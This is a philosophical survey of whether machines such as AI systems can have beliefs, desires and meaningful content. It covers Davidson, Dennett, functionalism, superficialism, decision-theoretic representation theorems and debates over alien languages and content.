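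Opponents can accept this argument and keep their views. If acting requires beliefs, an eliminativist will conclude that nobody ever acts, and a parochialist will conclude that machines don't. To persuade them, a universalist has to start from something they already grant, such as that a chess program keeps beating new players. The claim worth debating is that any system that reliably brings about certain results in varied circumstances has beliefs and desires, whether or not people call what it does "acting".

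### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker without already knowing anything about his language or beliefs. His example in *Radical Interpretation* (1973) is Kurt, who accepts the sentence "Es regnet" as true when it is raining nearby. After enough observations like this, an interpreter can propose that "Es regnet", when a German speaker says it, is true if and only if it is raining near the speaker.

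The proposal depends on an assumption about Kurt's beliefs. If he says "Es regnet" under a clear sky, he may be wrong about the weather, or he may be right and mean something else. What he says depends on both his beliefs and his meanings, so the interpreter can't work out either until she has assumed something about the other. Davidson's solution, the *principle of charity*, is to assume that Kurt's beliefs are mostly true and reasonably consistent, and to interpret his words accordingly. She can still decide that he has made a mistake, so long as mistakes are the exception.

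Davidson thought that a belief, even a false one, gets its subject from the many true beliefs around it. Someone who thinks the earth is flat must believe plenty of truths about the earth, or her mistake wouldn't be about the earth. So a creature whose supposed beliefs were mostly false or wildly inconsistent would have no beliefs at all. This is why Davidson treated charity as necessary for attributing beliefs to anyone, rather than as a kindness or a guess about what people are usually like.

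In practice, "true" here means true as far as the interpreter can tell, and she and Kurt might make the same mistakes. Davidson tried to rule this out by imagining an interpreter who knows everything. She would use the same method, so she too would find Kurt mostly right, and because she knows everything, he would in fact be mostly right. But we learn something about Kurt from this only if such an interpreter could make sense of him, and anyone who suspects that he is mostly wrong has little reason to grant that she could.

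Davidson's method of interpretation isn't limited to human beings. A talking machine would count as having beliefs and desires if someone could successfully interpret what it said. But in *Thought and Talk* (1975), he argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it understands that a belief may be mistaken, and that it can understand this only if it interprets the speech of others. This requirement excludes dogs and infants, however successfully they act.

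An eliminativist can treat all this as advice for people who insist on describing one another in terms of beliefs. Exorcists may also have had careful rules for working out which demon was to blame, but such rules wouldn't show that demons exist. Davidson answered that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to know about Kurt's beliefs. If so, successful interpretation shows that Kurt has the beliefs, not just that someone can apply the concept to him. But this is a claim about what beliefs are, and someone who agrees with Ramsey and colleagues that beliefs must be separate inner states will reject it.

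A parochialist can accept even that claim. On Davidson's view, conduct is intelligible if it turns out mostly right and rational by the interpreter's standards, and the only interpreters so far have been human. A machine might run a power station very well although no interpretation of its states made them mostly true or sensible by those standards. Davidson would then have to say that it has no beliefs. (He would add that it has no thoughts of any other kind, which is part of his case against radically different conceptual schemes.)

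### The intentional stance

Dennett sets a lower standard, which doesn't require language. As Frankish (2024) explains in *What are large language models doing?*, Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do:

- From the *physical stance*, an observer works out what will happen from the system's physical state and the laws of physics.
- From the *design stance*, she assumes that the system will do what engineers or evolution designed it to do.
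- From the *intentional stance*, she assumes that the system is rational. She works out what it ought to believe and want, given its senses, needs and history, and predicts that it will do what makes sense in the light of those beliefs and desires.

Suppose an animal is dehydrated and can see a pool. An observer taking the intentional stance assumes that it wants to drink and believes there is water in the pool, so she predicts that it will go there. If she also thinks it has noticed a predator beside the pool, she predicts that it will stay away. She has to assign beliefs and desires in groups because she can't predict what the animal will do from a single belief.

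According to Dennett, any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great variety by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". For example, someone playing against a chess computer can't trace what its circuits are doing, so she has to predict its moves by asking whether it wants her bishop and whether it thinks she will trade her queen for its knight.

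Dennett adds two restrictions. An observer should use the intentional stance only if it predicts things that she couldn't feasibly predict in another way, and she shouldn't ascribe more detailed beliefs than she needs. He is willing to treat a thermostat as a very simple believer. But a thermostat can't distinguish rooms and boilers from other things, so he thinks it believes only that something or other is too something or other, not that the room is too hot.

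The word "feasibly" might seem to make having beliefs depend on who is watching. Martians who were good enough at physics could predict every movement a person made, and would never need to mention beliefs. Dennett replies that they would still miss a real pattern. They might predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for shares, without seeing that countless other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

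This is a convincing argument that there are patterns in people's behaviour that a purely physical description leaves out, and there seems to be no reason why machines couldn't have them too. Dennett goes further and says that to have beliefs is to fit such a pattern.

Dennett regards beliefs as what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "abstracta", which are real but which brain science could neither discover nor eliminate. A centre of gravity is similar, since nobody could find one by sawing a chair in half, but its position affects whether the chair tips over. The eliminativist's reply that false theories often look successful doesn't damage this view, because Dennett isn't inferring hidden causes from successful predictions. A better reply is that people who talk about beliefs mean more by the word than Dennett does, and that the extra part doesn't exist.

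A parochialist can object to the step in which the observer works out what a system *ought* to want. An animal's needs give her a good starting point. With a machine, she may have to guess its desires from its behaviour, and if it then does something unexpected, she can revise her guess to fit. The strategy is impressive only when it predicts new behaviour without such revisions.

The parochialist can also say that treating a machine as a believer is useful even though it isn't one. Dennett thinks there is no non-arbitrary way to separate real believers from systems that are merely convenient to treat as believers. That may only show that the boundary is vague, like the one between hills and mountains, but the parochialist still has to explain roughly what the difference is. Frankish offers one possible explanation. He thinks humans have two kinds of belief. The basic kind is the one Dennett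 describes. The other involves using language to commit oneself to a claim, and only humans have it. If he is right, parochialism is true of the second kind of belief and false of the first.

### Two versions of functionalism

Functionalists look for beliefs inside the system. David Lewis's version begins with the platitudes of common sense, which he would join into one long sentence. He then replaces the mental words with variables, a technique he took from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. For example, suppose the only platitude were this:

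- Dry soil nearby causes the belief that the soil is dry, which combines with the desire for wet soil to cause watering.

After the replacement, it becomes:

- There are states x and y such that dry soil nearby causes x, and x combines with y to cause watering.

The new sentence contains no mental words. If a creature has a pair of states, x and y, that at least approximately fit the sentence, then x is the belief and y is the desire. If nothing comes close to fitting, there is no such belief.

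The greenhouse program fits this sentence easily. It would fit the full collection of platitudes much less well, because they would also mention doubt, surprise, memory and changing one's mind.

Lewis's version doesn't imply that every successful system has beliefs. A program could play noughts and crosses using a table that lists the best reply to every possible position. It would never lose, and an opponent might predict that it will block her line because it wants to stop her winning. But each entry in the table determines a move on its own, whereas beliefs are supposed to combine with desires to produce action, so nothing in the program plays the role of either.

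A universalist can reply that this only works for trivial games. Such a table for chess would be far too large to build, so a good chess program has to store information in a form it can reuse in new positions. The same is true of any machine that copes with a wide range of circumstances. This is a strong reason to expect capable machines to have something that does part of what beliefs do, but a weaker reason to expect them to have beliefs, since they could store information as Network A does, with no separate state for each thing learned.

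Psychofunctionalists take the roles that define mental states from scientific psychology instead of common sense. Suppose psychologists discovered that people briefly accept everything they hear and only then consider rejecting it. On the psychofunctionalist view, this process would be part of what it is to be a belief. A machine that checked every claim before storing it would then have no beliefs, even if it used the claims just as people use their beliefs.

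A parochialist should find this attractive, because it gives her a requirement that machines could fail to meet. But she has to decide how detailed the psychology should be. A theory that covers all mammals will exclude fewer machines than one that covers only adult humans, and Block's dilemma about chauvinism and liberalism arises again for every choice. She also has to explain why an everyday word should depend on an unfinished science. She could borrow Lycan's view that "belief" refers to the kind of inner state people have been in contact with all along, and let psychologists describe that state. This helps only if the familiar cases of belief have something internal in common, as most samples of water do.

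An eliminativist can also accept either version of functionalism, agreeing about what a belief would have to be but denying that people have any. Functionalism provides a test for whether a state exists, but showing that humans or machines pass it requires further evidence.

### Beliefs on the surface

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, argues for *superficialism* about belief, the view that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts about her that are fairly easy to observe, not on what is inside her. He counts Davidson and Dennett as superficialists. On their theories, a solid block of balsa wood would think that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always behaved exactly like a person who thinks so, though no real block of wood could behave this way.

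Schwitzgebel's own version also counts tendencies to have certain conscious experiences and draw certain conclusions as part of the surface. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will tend to say so when asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted when she sees them, and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. Having the belief consists in having enough tendencies of this kind. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. Being an extravert consists in having sociable tendencies. An extravert's brain causes those tendencies, but a creature with a completely different brain could have them too.

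He supports this by imagining an alien whose insides are as different from ours as possible. It recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, exclaims something in its own language, and would buy a pair only as a joke. He suggests that most people would naturally say the alien finds the dungarees hideous, and that they would deny this of a creature built just like us that had no tendency to avoid, criticise or dislike the dungarees.

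He also argues against reserving "belief" for creatures built like humans. Suppose Trina and Jordan both have all the tendencies, but Jordan is built differently inside, so we say that Trina *believes* that the dungarees are hideous and Jordan *schmelieves* it. We would soon want a third word for what they have in common. That word would be more useful than the other two in daily life, where we care what our friends will say, do and feel, and hardly ever know what goes on inside them. He concludes that the third word expresses what we meant by "believe" all along, or should have meant.

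The parochialist can reply that if the wider concept is only what we *should* have meant, it is a successor concept, and she may be right about the concept people have now. The example also depends on Jordan matching Trina in every relevant tendency. A real machine might match Trina in ordinary conversation but behave very differently in an emergency. Someone relying on it would want to know how it was built, because that would help predict when it would behave differently from Trina.

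On Schwitzgebel's view, a system with no conscious experience, however capable, is at best an in-between case of belief, because people care about what others feel and think as well as what they do. He suggests a separate concept, "belief*", for systems that meet all the conditions for belief except conscious experience. His view therefore supports universalism about conscious creatures more strongly than universalism about agents.

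An eliminativist may object that people treat beliefs as inner causes, as when they say that Trina returned the dungarees *because* she thought they were hideous. One reply is that a belief could explain an action in the way that fragility explains why a glass breaks, even though fragility is only a tendency to break. The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko, however, thinks that the ordinary concept of belief does require stored inner states that cause behaviour. He concludes that people are mistaken about what kind of thing beliefs are, but he still thinks that statements about beliefs can be true.

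Schwitzgebel suspects that the ordinary concept of belief contains elements of both accounts, and that philosophers can make it precise in more than one way. This seems plausible, and it weakens both his case and the eliminativist's. If nobody has settled whether a belief needs an inner cause, the lack of one doesn't prove that there are no beliefs, and the right pattern of tendencies doesn't prove that there are any until people decide to use the word that way.

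### Probabilities from choices

Decision theory seems to offer a way to avoid these arguments about a word. In this theory, an *act* is an option whose outcome depends on which of several possible *states* of the world is actual. An act's *expected utility* is the average value (or utility) of its outcomes across the states, weighted by the probability of each state.

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences between acts satisfy certain axioms, we can assign probabilities to states and utilities to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. This result is a *representation theorem*. One of the axioms implies that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another implies, roughly, that replacing an outcome with a better one never makes an act worse.

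A universalist can use the theorem as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable agent will have preferences that satisfy the axioms. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each exchange and end up with what it had at the start.
2. By the theorem, anyone can represent such an agent as having probabilities and utilities.
3. Probabilities are degrees of belief, and utilities are strengths of desire.
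4. So a sufficiently capable agent has beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of.

The third step is the weakest. Suppose a more advanced greenhouse program has to choose between planting tomatoes and planting lettuce before anyone knows whether the summer will be warm or cool. It chooses tomatoes. Here are two descriptions of its reasons:

| | Warm summer | Cool summer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
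| **First description: probability** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Tomatoes | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Lettuce | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Second description: probability** | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Tomatoes | 6.25 | 10 | 7 |
| Lettuce | 3.75 | 15 | 6 |

On the first description, the program considers a warm summer and a cool one equally likely. On the second, it is fairly confident that the summer will be warm, but it cares four times as much about any given harvest if the summer is cool. The second description multiplies the first one's utilities by 0.625 for a warm summer and by 2.5 for a cool one. These factors are the old probabilities divided by the new ones (0.5/0.8 and 0.5/0.2), so they cancel the change in probability.

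Watching the program choose between more crops wouldn't help decide between the two descriptions. If a crop's utility on the first description is *a* in a warm summer and *b* in a cool one, its expected utility is 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*. On the second description it is 0.8 × 0.625*a* + 0.2 × 2.5*b*, which is the same. One could construct a similar description using any other probabilities above zero.

Savage's theorem appears to give a single correct set of probabilities only because it comes with the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains that choices can't support this assumption, because the same choices can satisfy Savage's axioms under different descriptions of the outcomes. In his example, two currencies are worth the same in one state, but in another state one is worth half as much as the other. The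 same choices can then give a state a probability of one half if a theorist counts payments in one currency, and one third if she counts them in the other.

An observer could get other evidence by asking the program what it expects, if it can answer, though she would then be relying on more than its choices. Or she could let it affect the weather in the greenhouse. If it had already planted lettuce, the program in the first description wouldn't care whether the summer was warm or cool, while the program in the second would try to make it cool. Many decision theorists think that choices can reveal beliefs only when the agent has some influence over which state occurs. Baccelli argues that, given some further assumptions, choices can sometimes reveal beliefs without that influence.

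### Two psychologies or two notations

Some alternative descriptions are less worrying than they look. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. For example, we can replace each probability p with 9p + 1, so that the program's degree of belief is 5.5 for a warm summer and 5.5 for a cool one. The rule for combining beliefs with utilities must also change. For each state, we multiply the utility by the degree of belief and subtract the utility, then add the results. Tomatoes score (55 − 10) + (22 − 4) = 63, and lettuce scores (33 − 6) + (33 − 6) = 54, so the program still prefers tomatoes.

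Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, argues that this is the same psychology in a different notation, much as we can measure length on an unusual scale if we rewrite the laws of physics to suit it. But he thinks the two descriptions in the table describe different psychologies. Lettuce is worth 6 in both kinds of summer on the first description, but on the second it is worth 3.75 in one kind and 15 in the other, and no change of scale could turn a single value into two different ones.

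Whether this matters depends on what the probabilities represent. Elliott contrasts two positions. *Constructivists* think that preferences are basic and that probabilities only summarise them. On this view, both descriptions in the table summarise the same preferences, and there is no further fact about which kind of summer the program expects. The universalist's argument then succeeds, but its conclusion means little more than that the program's choices are coherent.

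*Realists* think that probabilities represent psychological states, which exist independently of an agent's preferences and help to cause them. If they are right, at most one description in the table is correct, and the theorem doesn't show that either is. A machine that looked up its choices in a stored list could satisfy Savage's axioms without having any such states. So the theorem shows that a certain description fits the agent, which makes it useful for predicting the agent's choices, but it doesn't show that the agent has the states described.

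The eliminativist can also ask what "preference" means in the premises. If a preference is an attitude similar to desire, the argument assumes part of what it is supposed to prove. If it is only a tendency to choose one thing over another, she can agree that capable machines and people have preferences but deny that any beliefs or desires underlie them.

The parochialist replies instead that people often violate the axioms, yet we still take them to have beliefs. The economist Maurice Allais showed such violations in the 1950s by offering people choices between gambles. So perfectly coherent preferences aren't what makes people believers, and a machine could have them without being a believer in the same sense.

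She can add that the theorist, not the agent, chose to divide the possibilities into warm and cool summers. The program's sensors might record only a series of numbers, and it might group them in a way that matches no human idea of the weather. The statement "It gives a warm summer a probability of 0.5" could then fit all the program's choices without describing anything the program represents.

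## Languages and thoughts with contents unlike ours

If the greenhouse program groups its sensor readings in a way that matches no human idea of the weather, an observer who says that it expects a warm summer misdescribes it. Its states could still have *alien content*, which no human sentence or concept expresses, so her error does not show that they have no content.

Cappelen and Dever imagine researchers who want to know why people in a community are dying younger than before. The researchers give a data-mining program medical records, weather reports, crime statistics and traffic data. It finds a factor that matters and picks out as examples some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. These might all have to do with a disease nobody has named yet. Or the factor might cut across human categories such as disease and violence so badly that the researchers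 can't tell what sort of thing to look for.

The possibility of contents unlike ours is awkward for both parochialists and universalists, because both might assume that a state has meaning only if human semantic categories fit it. A parochialist might argue on this basis that machines' states have no meaning because the categories don't fit them, while a universalist might argue that the categories must fit because the states have meaning.

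### Odd words and odd sentences

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue". For some future time t, a thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. A green emerald in a jeweller's window is grue, and so is a blue sapphire that nobody digs up until after t. The program's factor might be an even stranger category of this kind.

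Eklund thinks there could obviously be languages with such predicates, including some that people could never learn in practice. But he doesn't call these languages alien, because "That is grue" works in the same way as "That is green". A speaker uses either sentence to pick out a thing and describe it. He reserves "alien" for languages whose meanings have a different structure. In *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024), he treats alienness as a relation between languages. One language is alien relative to another if it has structural resources that the other lacks. A language could therefore be alien relative to English without English being alien relative to it.

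Convincing examples of languages or thoughts with contents unlike ours are hard to find. In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund discusses a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a language with no nouns, in which "The moon rose above the river" becomes something like "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". The language is strange, but it relies on verbs, which are familiar.

Frank Ramsey pointed out that nothing rules out a proposition whose parts are all of one type. In English, "Socrates Plato" isn't a sentence, and Peter Sullivan, discussing Ramsey, suggests that any type of expression that did combine with itself would belong to a way of thinking altogether alien to us. But Eklund shows that a community could adopt the rule that two names side by side mean that a certain relation holds between the people named. If the relation is teaching, "Socrates Plato" means that Socrates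 taught Plato. If it is identity, the sentence means that Socrates was Plato, which is false. A similar rule could make "mortal senile wise" mean that something is mortal, senile and wise. Although these sentences look alien, English speakers can say exactly the same things.

Agustín Rayo's list language is a harder case. Its sentences are lists of symbols that all belong to one category, and each list corresponds to a set of *possible worlds*, or complete ways things could be. In a toy version, the possible worlds are points on a square map, and the language has four symbols, a, b, c and d. The first symbol in a list selects a quarter of the map, the next selects a quarter of that quarter, and so on. The list "b d a" selects one sixty-fourth of the map, and it is true if the actual world lies in that region. So the list has a truth condition, even though none of its symbols refers to a thing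 or describes one. Eklund compares the structure of these lists to that of coordinates.

He raises two doubts about this example. The first is whether the lists represent anything, since it is easy to pair things with sets of possible worlds. The suits of the cards in a shuffled pack would pick out a region of the map by the same rule, but the pack doesn't represent anything about the world. The second is whether the lists are alien even if they do represent something. Someone who read "b d a" and thought "It's raining in Paris" would be using the list as a code for an ordinary thought.

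Some philosophers would settle both questions by saying what propositions are. If every simple proposition consists of objects and a property or relation, as Bertrand Russell thought, then no sentence can express an alien one. This answer depends on a theory of propositions that philosophers developed with familiar sentences in mind. Another approach is to look at the thinker who uses the language. Rayo's lists would then be alien only if someone could use them without first turning them into thoughts about objects and their properties. Eklund isn't sure how attractive this approach is, but it explains what is wrong with both the cards and the code. Nobody uses the pack of cards to think about the world, and the person with the code thinks about the world in the usual way.

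Maps raise the same difficulty. Cappelen and Dever imagine a program that keeps redesigning the maps it makes. It adopts unfamiliar geometries and stops separating distances in space from distances in time or politics, until nobody can recognise its output as a map. But output that people can't read may still have ordinary content, as a well-encrypted dinner invitation does. In a review of Eklund's book *Alien Structure*, Mahant (2025) reports that Eklund thinks even ordinary maps may have the same kinds of content as sentences, despite looking different.

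If strange symbols can have ordinary contents, ordinary symbols could also have strange ones. Mahant asks how anyone could tell, since people can observe only the symbols. Eklund offers a speculative example based on work by Gabe Dupre, who defends Noam Chomsky's view that people learn languages using inborn structures specific to language. If that is right, a program that learned English by general methods might produce familiar sentences whose underlying structure was more like that of coordinates. Eklund also gives reasons to doubt this. A general learning method could pick up the structure that English has, and a program's sentences, like ours, follow rules about which kinds of word can go together. He finds it easier to believe that a program would use an alien structure in a language it had developed for itself.

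### Descriptions without truth conditions

A language could also differ from ours by having no sentences with truth conditions. Eklund doesn't find this very strange in itself, because *expressivists* say something similar about sentences such as "Stealing is wrong", which they think express attitudes. It would be stranger if a representation described the world, as "It is raining" does, and still had no truth condition.

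A weather forecast comes close. Suppose a program gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If it rains, the program scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, the score is (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49, which is worse. The forecast is supposed to fit the weather, and the weather makes it better or worse, but not true or false.

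The forecast is just as useful if today's conditions already settle tomorrow's weather, in which case there is no real 70 per cent chance of rain that could make it true. Forecasts are hardly alien, since people understand them. Cappelen and Dever have in mind contents that only a complicated set of constraints on probabilities could capture. But the simple case shows that a representation can be assessed against the world without being true or false.

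### The case against alien languages

Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we can make no sense of a language that nobody could translate into ours. People who believe in such languages sometimes say that each language organises reality in its own way. Davidson replied that organising something, such as a cupboard, means arranging the things in it. If a language organises reality, there must be things that it arranges, and once we can say what they are, we have begun to translate the language.

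Others say that an alien language might fit reality even though we couldn't translate it. Davidson thought that fitting reality is just being true, so they must mean that the language's sentences are mostly true but we can't translate them. But our grasp of truth comes from examples such as "'Es regnet' is true if and only if it is raining", and we have to translate a sentence to write one of these. He concluded that we have no idea what truth would be in a language we could never translate.

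We can test this argument by imagining a community whose language is poorer than English. Its speakers can say "Anna is wet" and "Ben is wet", but they have no words like "everyone" or "someone" and no other way to generalise. They couldn't translate "Everyone who waits gets wet". If they reasoned as Davidson did, they would conclude that nobody could make sense of that sentence being true. The sentence would still be true or false, even though they couldn't make sense of it. For all we know, we are in the same position with respect to some language richer than ours.

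Davidson could answer that these people would recognise English as a language because they could translate a good deal of it. That is fair, but it makes his argument stronger against completely alien languages than against those that only add something to ours. For partial failures of translation, he argued separately that when we can translate most of what people say, we can't clearly distinguish differences in their concepts from differences in their opinions, but lacking any way to generalise isn't a difference of opinion.

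Cappelen and Dever give two other replies. First, we might see that a creature was sorting objects intelligently and still find that none of our categories matched its own. Second, Davidson's method works by attributing beliefs and desires, or rational action, and a machine with alien contents might not have these. Davidson would say that a machine without beliefs doesn't mean anything, so the second reply will persuade only those who already think there can be content without belief.

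In *Truth and Predication* (2005), Davidson makes a separate claim, that every sentence depends on predication. Predication is supposed to explain why "Socrates is wise" is a statement and "Socrates, wisdom" is only a list. Eklund thinks Davidson was generalising from familiar languages, and he doesn't believe the argument about translation supports the claim either. In the toy version of Rayo's language, the rule for narrowing down the map does the job that predication does in English. Any language that builds sentences out of parts probably needs something to do that job, but it is hard to see why it has to be predication.

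David Lewis remarked that semantics must deal with truth conditions when he was arguing against explaining what sentences mean by translating them into another language. Someone could know which Finnish sentence translates a Hungarian one without understanding either, so a theory of meaning has to include what speakers understand, which Lewis took to be truth conditions. He later proposed that a community uses a language when its members try to say only what is true in it and tend to believe what others say in it.

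Eklund accepts that translation isn't enough, but he points out that truth conditions need not supply what is missing. A *verificationist*, for example, might say that understanding a mathematical sentence means knowing what would prove it. She could accept that truth and provability are different and still explain meaning in terms of provability alone. If Pietroski is right that human sentences are instructions for building concepts, Lewis's remark is false even of English.

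According to Mahant, Eklund argues for alien languages mainly by asking "why not?", since it would be a miracle if every possible language were familiar to us. This seems a good reason to ask Davidson and Lewis for more than examples from human languages. But it doesn't support the claim that any actual machine has alien contents, since someone could ask "why not?" about far less plausible candidates.

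### Adapting theories of meaning to machines

Even if alien contents are possible, something has to give a machine's states the contents they have. The first of Cappelen and Dever's two approaches removes the purely human details from existing theories of meaning. *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) shows how this might work.

Cappelen and Dever's example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that assesses mortgage applicants. They ask why one of its outputs means that an applicant is high risk. They begin with Kripke's account of names, in which someone names a baby and others pass the name on, intending to use it for the same person. Lycan's account of "belief" works similarly. SmartCredit has never named anything, and it has no intentions. But programmers trained it on old cases labelled "high risk" or "low risk". They scored its answers by how well they matched the labels, and the program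 changed the strengths of its internal connections in response. Cappelen and Dever propose that this training connects the output to the property of being high risk, much as a naming ceremony connects a name to a baby.

Removing too much detail would leave only the claim that content depends on some relation to the surroundings, which is not very informative. Even the version about training leaves some questions open. If the programmer labelled three people as high risk by mistake, the training might have connected the output to being high risk, or to being either high risk or one of those three people, a property rather like grue. Cappelen and Dever recommend choosing the theory of the program's meanings that would give its users the most knowledge. The right choice can then depend on who applies for loans and what the bank does with the results.

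This is a sensible way to interpret a tool, although it seems to let two copies of SmartCredit mean different things if they work for different banks. It suits a machine less well when nobody is using the machine to find anything out. Such a machine might have interests of its own, and Cappelen and Dever accept that it might then prefer a different standard.

They support their later approach, on which machines may need a different kind of account, by arguing that meaning could have been fixed differently even for people. "Aristotle" refers to the man at the start of a long chain of uses partly because speakers care who was at the start of it. If speakers had instead used the name for whoever best fitted their descriptions of him, those descriptions would have fixed its reference. For language models, they suggest, what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" could depend partly on how Common Crawl,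 an archive of web pages used in training, extracts and stores text. An unfamiliar process of this kind could still produce familiar meanings.

### The pet rock

If meaning can come about in unfamiliar ways, it may seem that anything could mean anything. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, follows no conventions and doesn't belong to any chain of speakers. Alex replies that this is how people come to mean things, whereas rocks do it with quartz, and his rock has a cluster of crystals on its upper left side.

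Alex is obviously wrong, but explaining his mistake takes some care because he is right that Beth's objections all come from theories about people. Cappelen and Dever compare meaning with an economic recession. Creatures without banks or jobs could have a recession, even though they couldn't have high unemployment. If they live by barter, a collapse in bartering might count as one. A widespread need for haircuts would not, because a recession is a slowdown in economic growth and needing haircuts has nothing to do with that.

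Similarly, if content consists of truth conditions, whatever gives a thing its content must explain why it has one truth condition and not another. A creature's different reactions to snow and sunshine could help explain this, but the position of the quartz could not, since it would be the same in any weather.

This answer is less helpful if the contents are alien too, because we then can't assume that they are truth conditions. Cappelen and Dever suggest asking what contents are for. They imagine a program that guides the world economy and whose contents are probabilities over sets of strategies for certain games. It has these contents because of the simulated games it plays and the way stock markets react to its outputs. We might accept this strange account if attributing those contents helped us to judge how well the program was guiding the economy. We have no similar reason to attribute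 contents to a rock, because nothing about its behaviour calls for this kind of judgment.

This seems the right way to exclude the rock, but it makes the two approaches more alike than they first appear. To recognise an unfamiliar process as one that produces meaning, Cappelen and Dever rely on a description of what contents do for people, with some of the human details removed. They say that some abstraction is necessary here. So even if what fixes meaning varies from one creature to another, all the cases must share something that makes them cases of *meaning*.

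### One theory or endlessly many

Eklund raises a related objection. If one account of what fixes meaning is correct for English and another for a machine's language, we can ask what makes each account correct for its language. We can then ask the same question about the answer, and so on forever. Cappelen and Dever welcome this endless series, and say that people's limited ability to follow it doesn't limit what is worth investigating. Eklund thinks the problem is more than practical, because if each fact about meaning depends on a further fact, the chain of dependence never ends, which many philosophers think is impossible.

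Eklund suggests a simpler picture, in which one general theory covers every language and particular theories for particular languages follow from it. Similarly, a single law of gravity covers falling objects on the Earth and the Moon. They accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface and about 1.6 near the Moon's, because the Moon is smaller and less massive. We don't need a higher law to determine which law of falling the Moon will have. Cappelen and Dever consider a general theory of this sort in a footnote and wonder how much of the disagreement is about terminology. Some of it may well be, but Eklund's picture avoids the endless series and shows that a universalist can accept a great deal of variety.

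Eklund also questions whether everything about how meaning works could have been different. *Externalism* is the view that what people mean depends partly on their surroundings, as in Putnam's example of Twin Earth. Cappelen and Dever argue that externalism is true of us only because of how we happen to use words. Eklund agrees that there could be people whose word "water" applied to anything that fitted their description of it, including Twin Earth's XYZ. But perhaps no creature could have thoughts unless it stood in the right relations to its surroundings. Externalism would then be true of every thinker, even if the details varied. If so, a machine's meanings could depend on its surroundings in a different way from human meanings, but they couldn't depend on its internal workings alone.

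Eklund thinks we can show that theories of meaning are too narrow without considering machines. Davidson imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being that comes into existence by chance. Theories that explain content by evolutionary history imply that Swampman has no thoughts, which is hard to believe. He is a more persuasive example than a machine because he is so like us, whereas people may talk about a machine's thoughts only for convenience. But his mind would have the same structure as ours, so he doesn't help us find alien contents.

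### Reaching alien contents

People can't translate alien contents, because no human sentence has the same meaning. Cappelen and Dever describe two alternatives, which they call *bridging* and *integration*.

Bridging means finding a human content that corresponds to the alien one well enough for some purpose. The human content might be similar to the alien one or capture part of it, as a description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows. Where neither is available, there may still be a systematic way to get from one to the other. An expressivist says that "ouch" expresses pain and doesn't describe anything. Someone who wants a description can replace "ouch" with "I am in pain", which doesn't mean the same but is a good guide to what is happening. In the same way, a person who understood only true-or-false statements could replace the forecast with "The program gives rain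 a probability of 0.7". She would learn something, although the new sentence is about the program rather than, like the forecast, about the weather.

Integration means acquiring the alien content. Cappelen and Dever's example is a new word, "gloobish". We could define it as "having the feature that the program picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy but achieves little, because the definition is in familiar terms and mentions only the program and its light. We want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself. People can use an expert's word with the expert's meaning by deferring to her, but it isn't clear that they can defer to a machine in the same way, especially if deferring to someone involves thinking that she knows more. Spending time interacting with the machine might be enough if its contents depended on causal contact with other users of its language, but people might never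 be able to join in if those contents depended on shared conventions of trust.

Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, is more optimistic about what people could say. Suppose that angels speak an alien language that includes the word "flurg". We can introduce our own word, F, and stipulate that it refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund anticipated this move and replied that F would not represent the thing the way angels do. He thinks that English can *describe* alien structure, for instance by saying that angels' words refer to something other than objects, but can't *present* it the way "Socrates is wise" presents an object as having a property.

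Richardson answers that what a symbol presents depends on how people use it. Even the letter "A" could present Socrates as wise, if the crossbar stood for Socrates, the upside-down V stood for being wise, and joining them meant that he was. So we could stipulate that F preserves whatever structure matters in "flurg". He admits that this might be impossible in practice, but sees no reason it should be impossible in principle. He concludes that human languages could represent anything that any language can. One might reply that a word with the structure of an angel's word is an alien word that English has borrowed, so it doesn't show what English could already represent.

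Richardson thinks that people could understand an alien language indirectly but probably not directly. Someone who understands an utterance *directly* has the thought it expresses when she hears it, while someone who understands it *indirectly* knows that it means such-and-such. People may lack the mental abilities needed to have the thoughts that an alien language expresses. He therefore redefines an alien language as one that people can understand directly only by using mental resources that familiar languages don't require, or by using the same resources in a fundamentally different way. If some language required mental images, for instance, and English didn't, that language would be alien even though most humans can form mental images.

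Indirect understanding may amount to very little. Somebody who knows no Greek can know that the first line of the *Iliad* means whatever it means, and can even introduce a word that means the same, but nobody would say she understands the line. Richardson's human has a little more if she also knows roughly what sort of thing the angels are talking about. How much more depends on the connections she can make between their language and hers. The researchers with the data-mining program could be in a similar position. They might know that its output stands for a factor that shortens lives, and even use the output to save people, without having the thought it expresses.

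### Human meaning as one case of a wider kind

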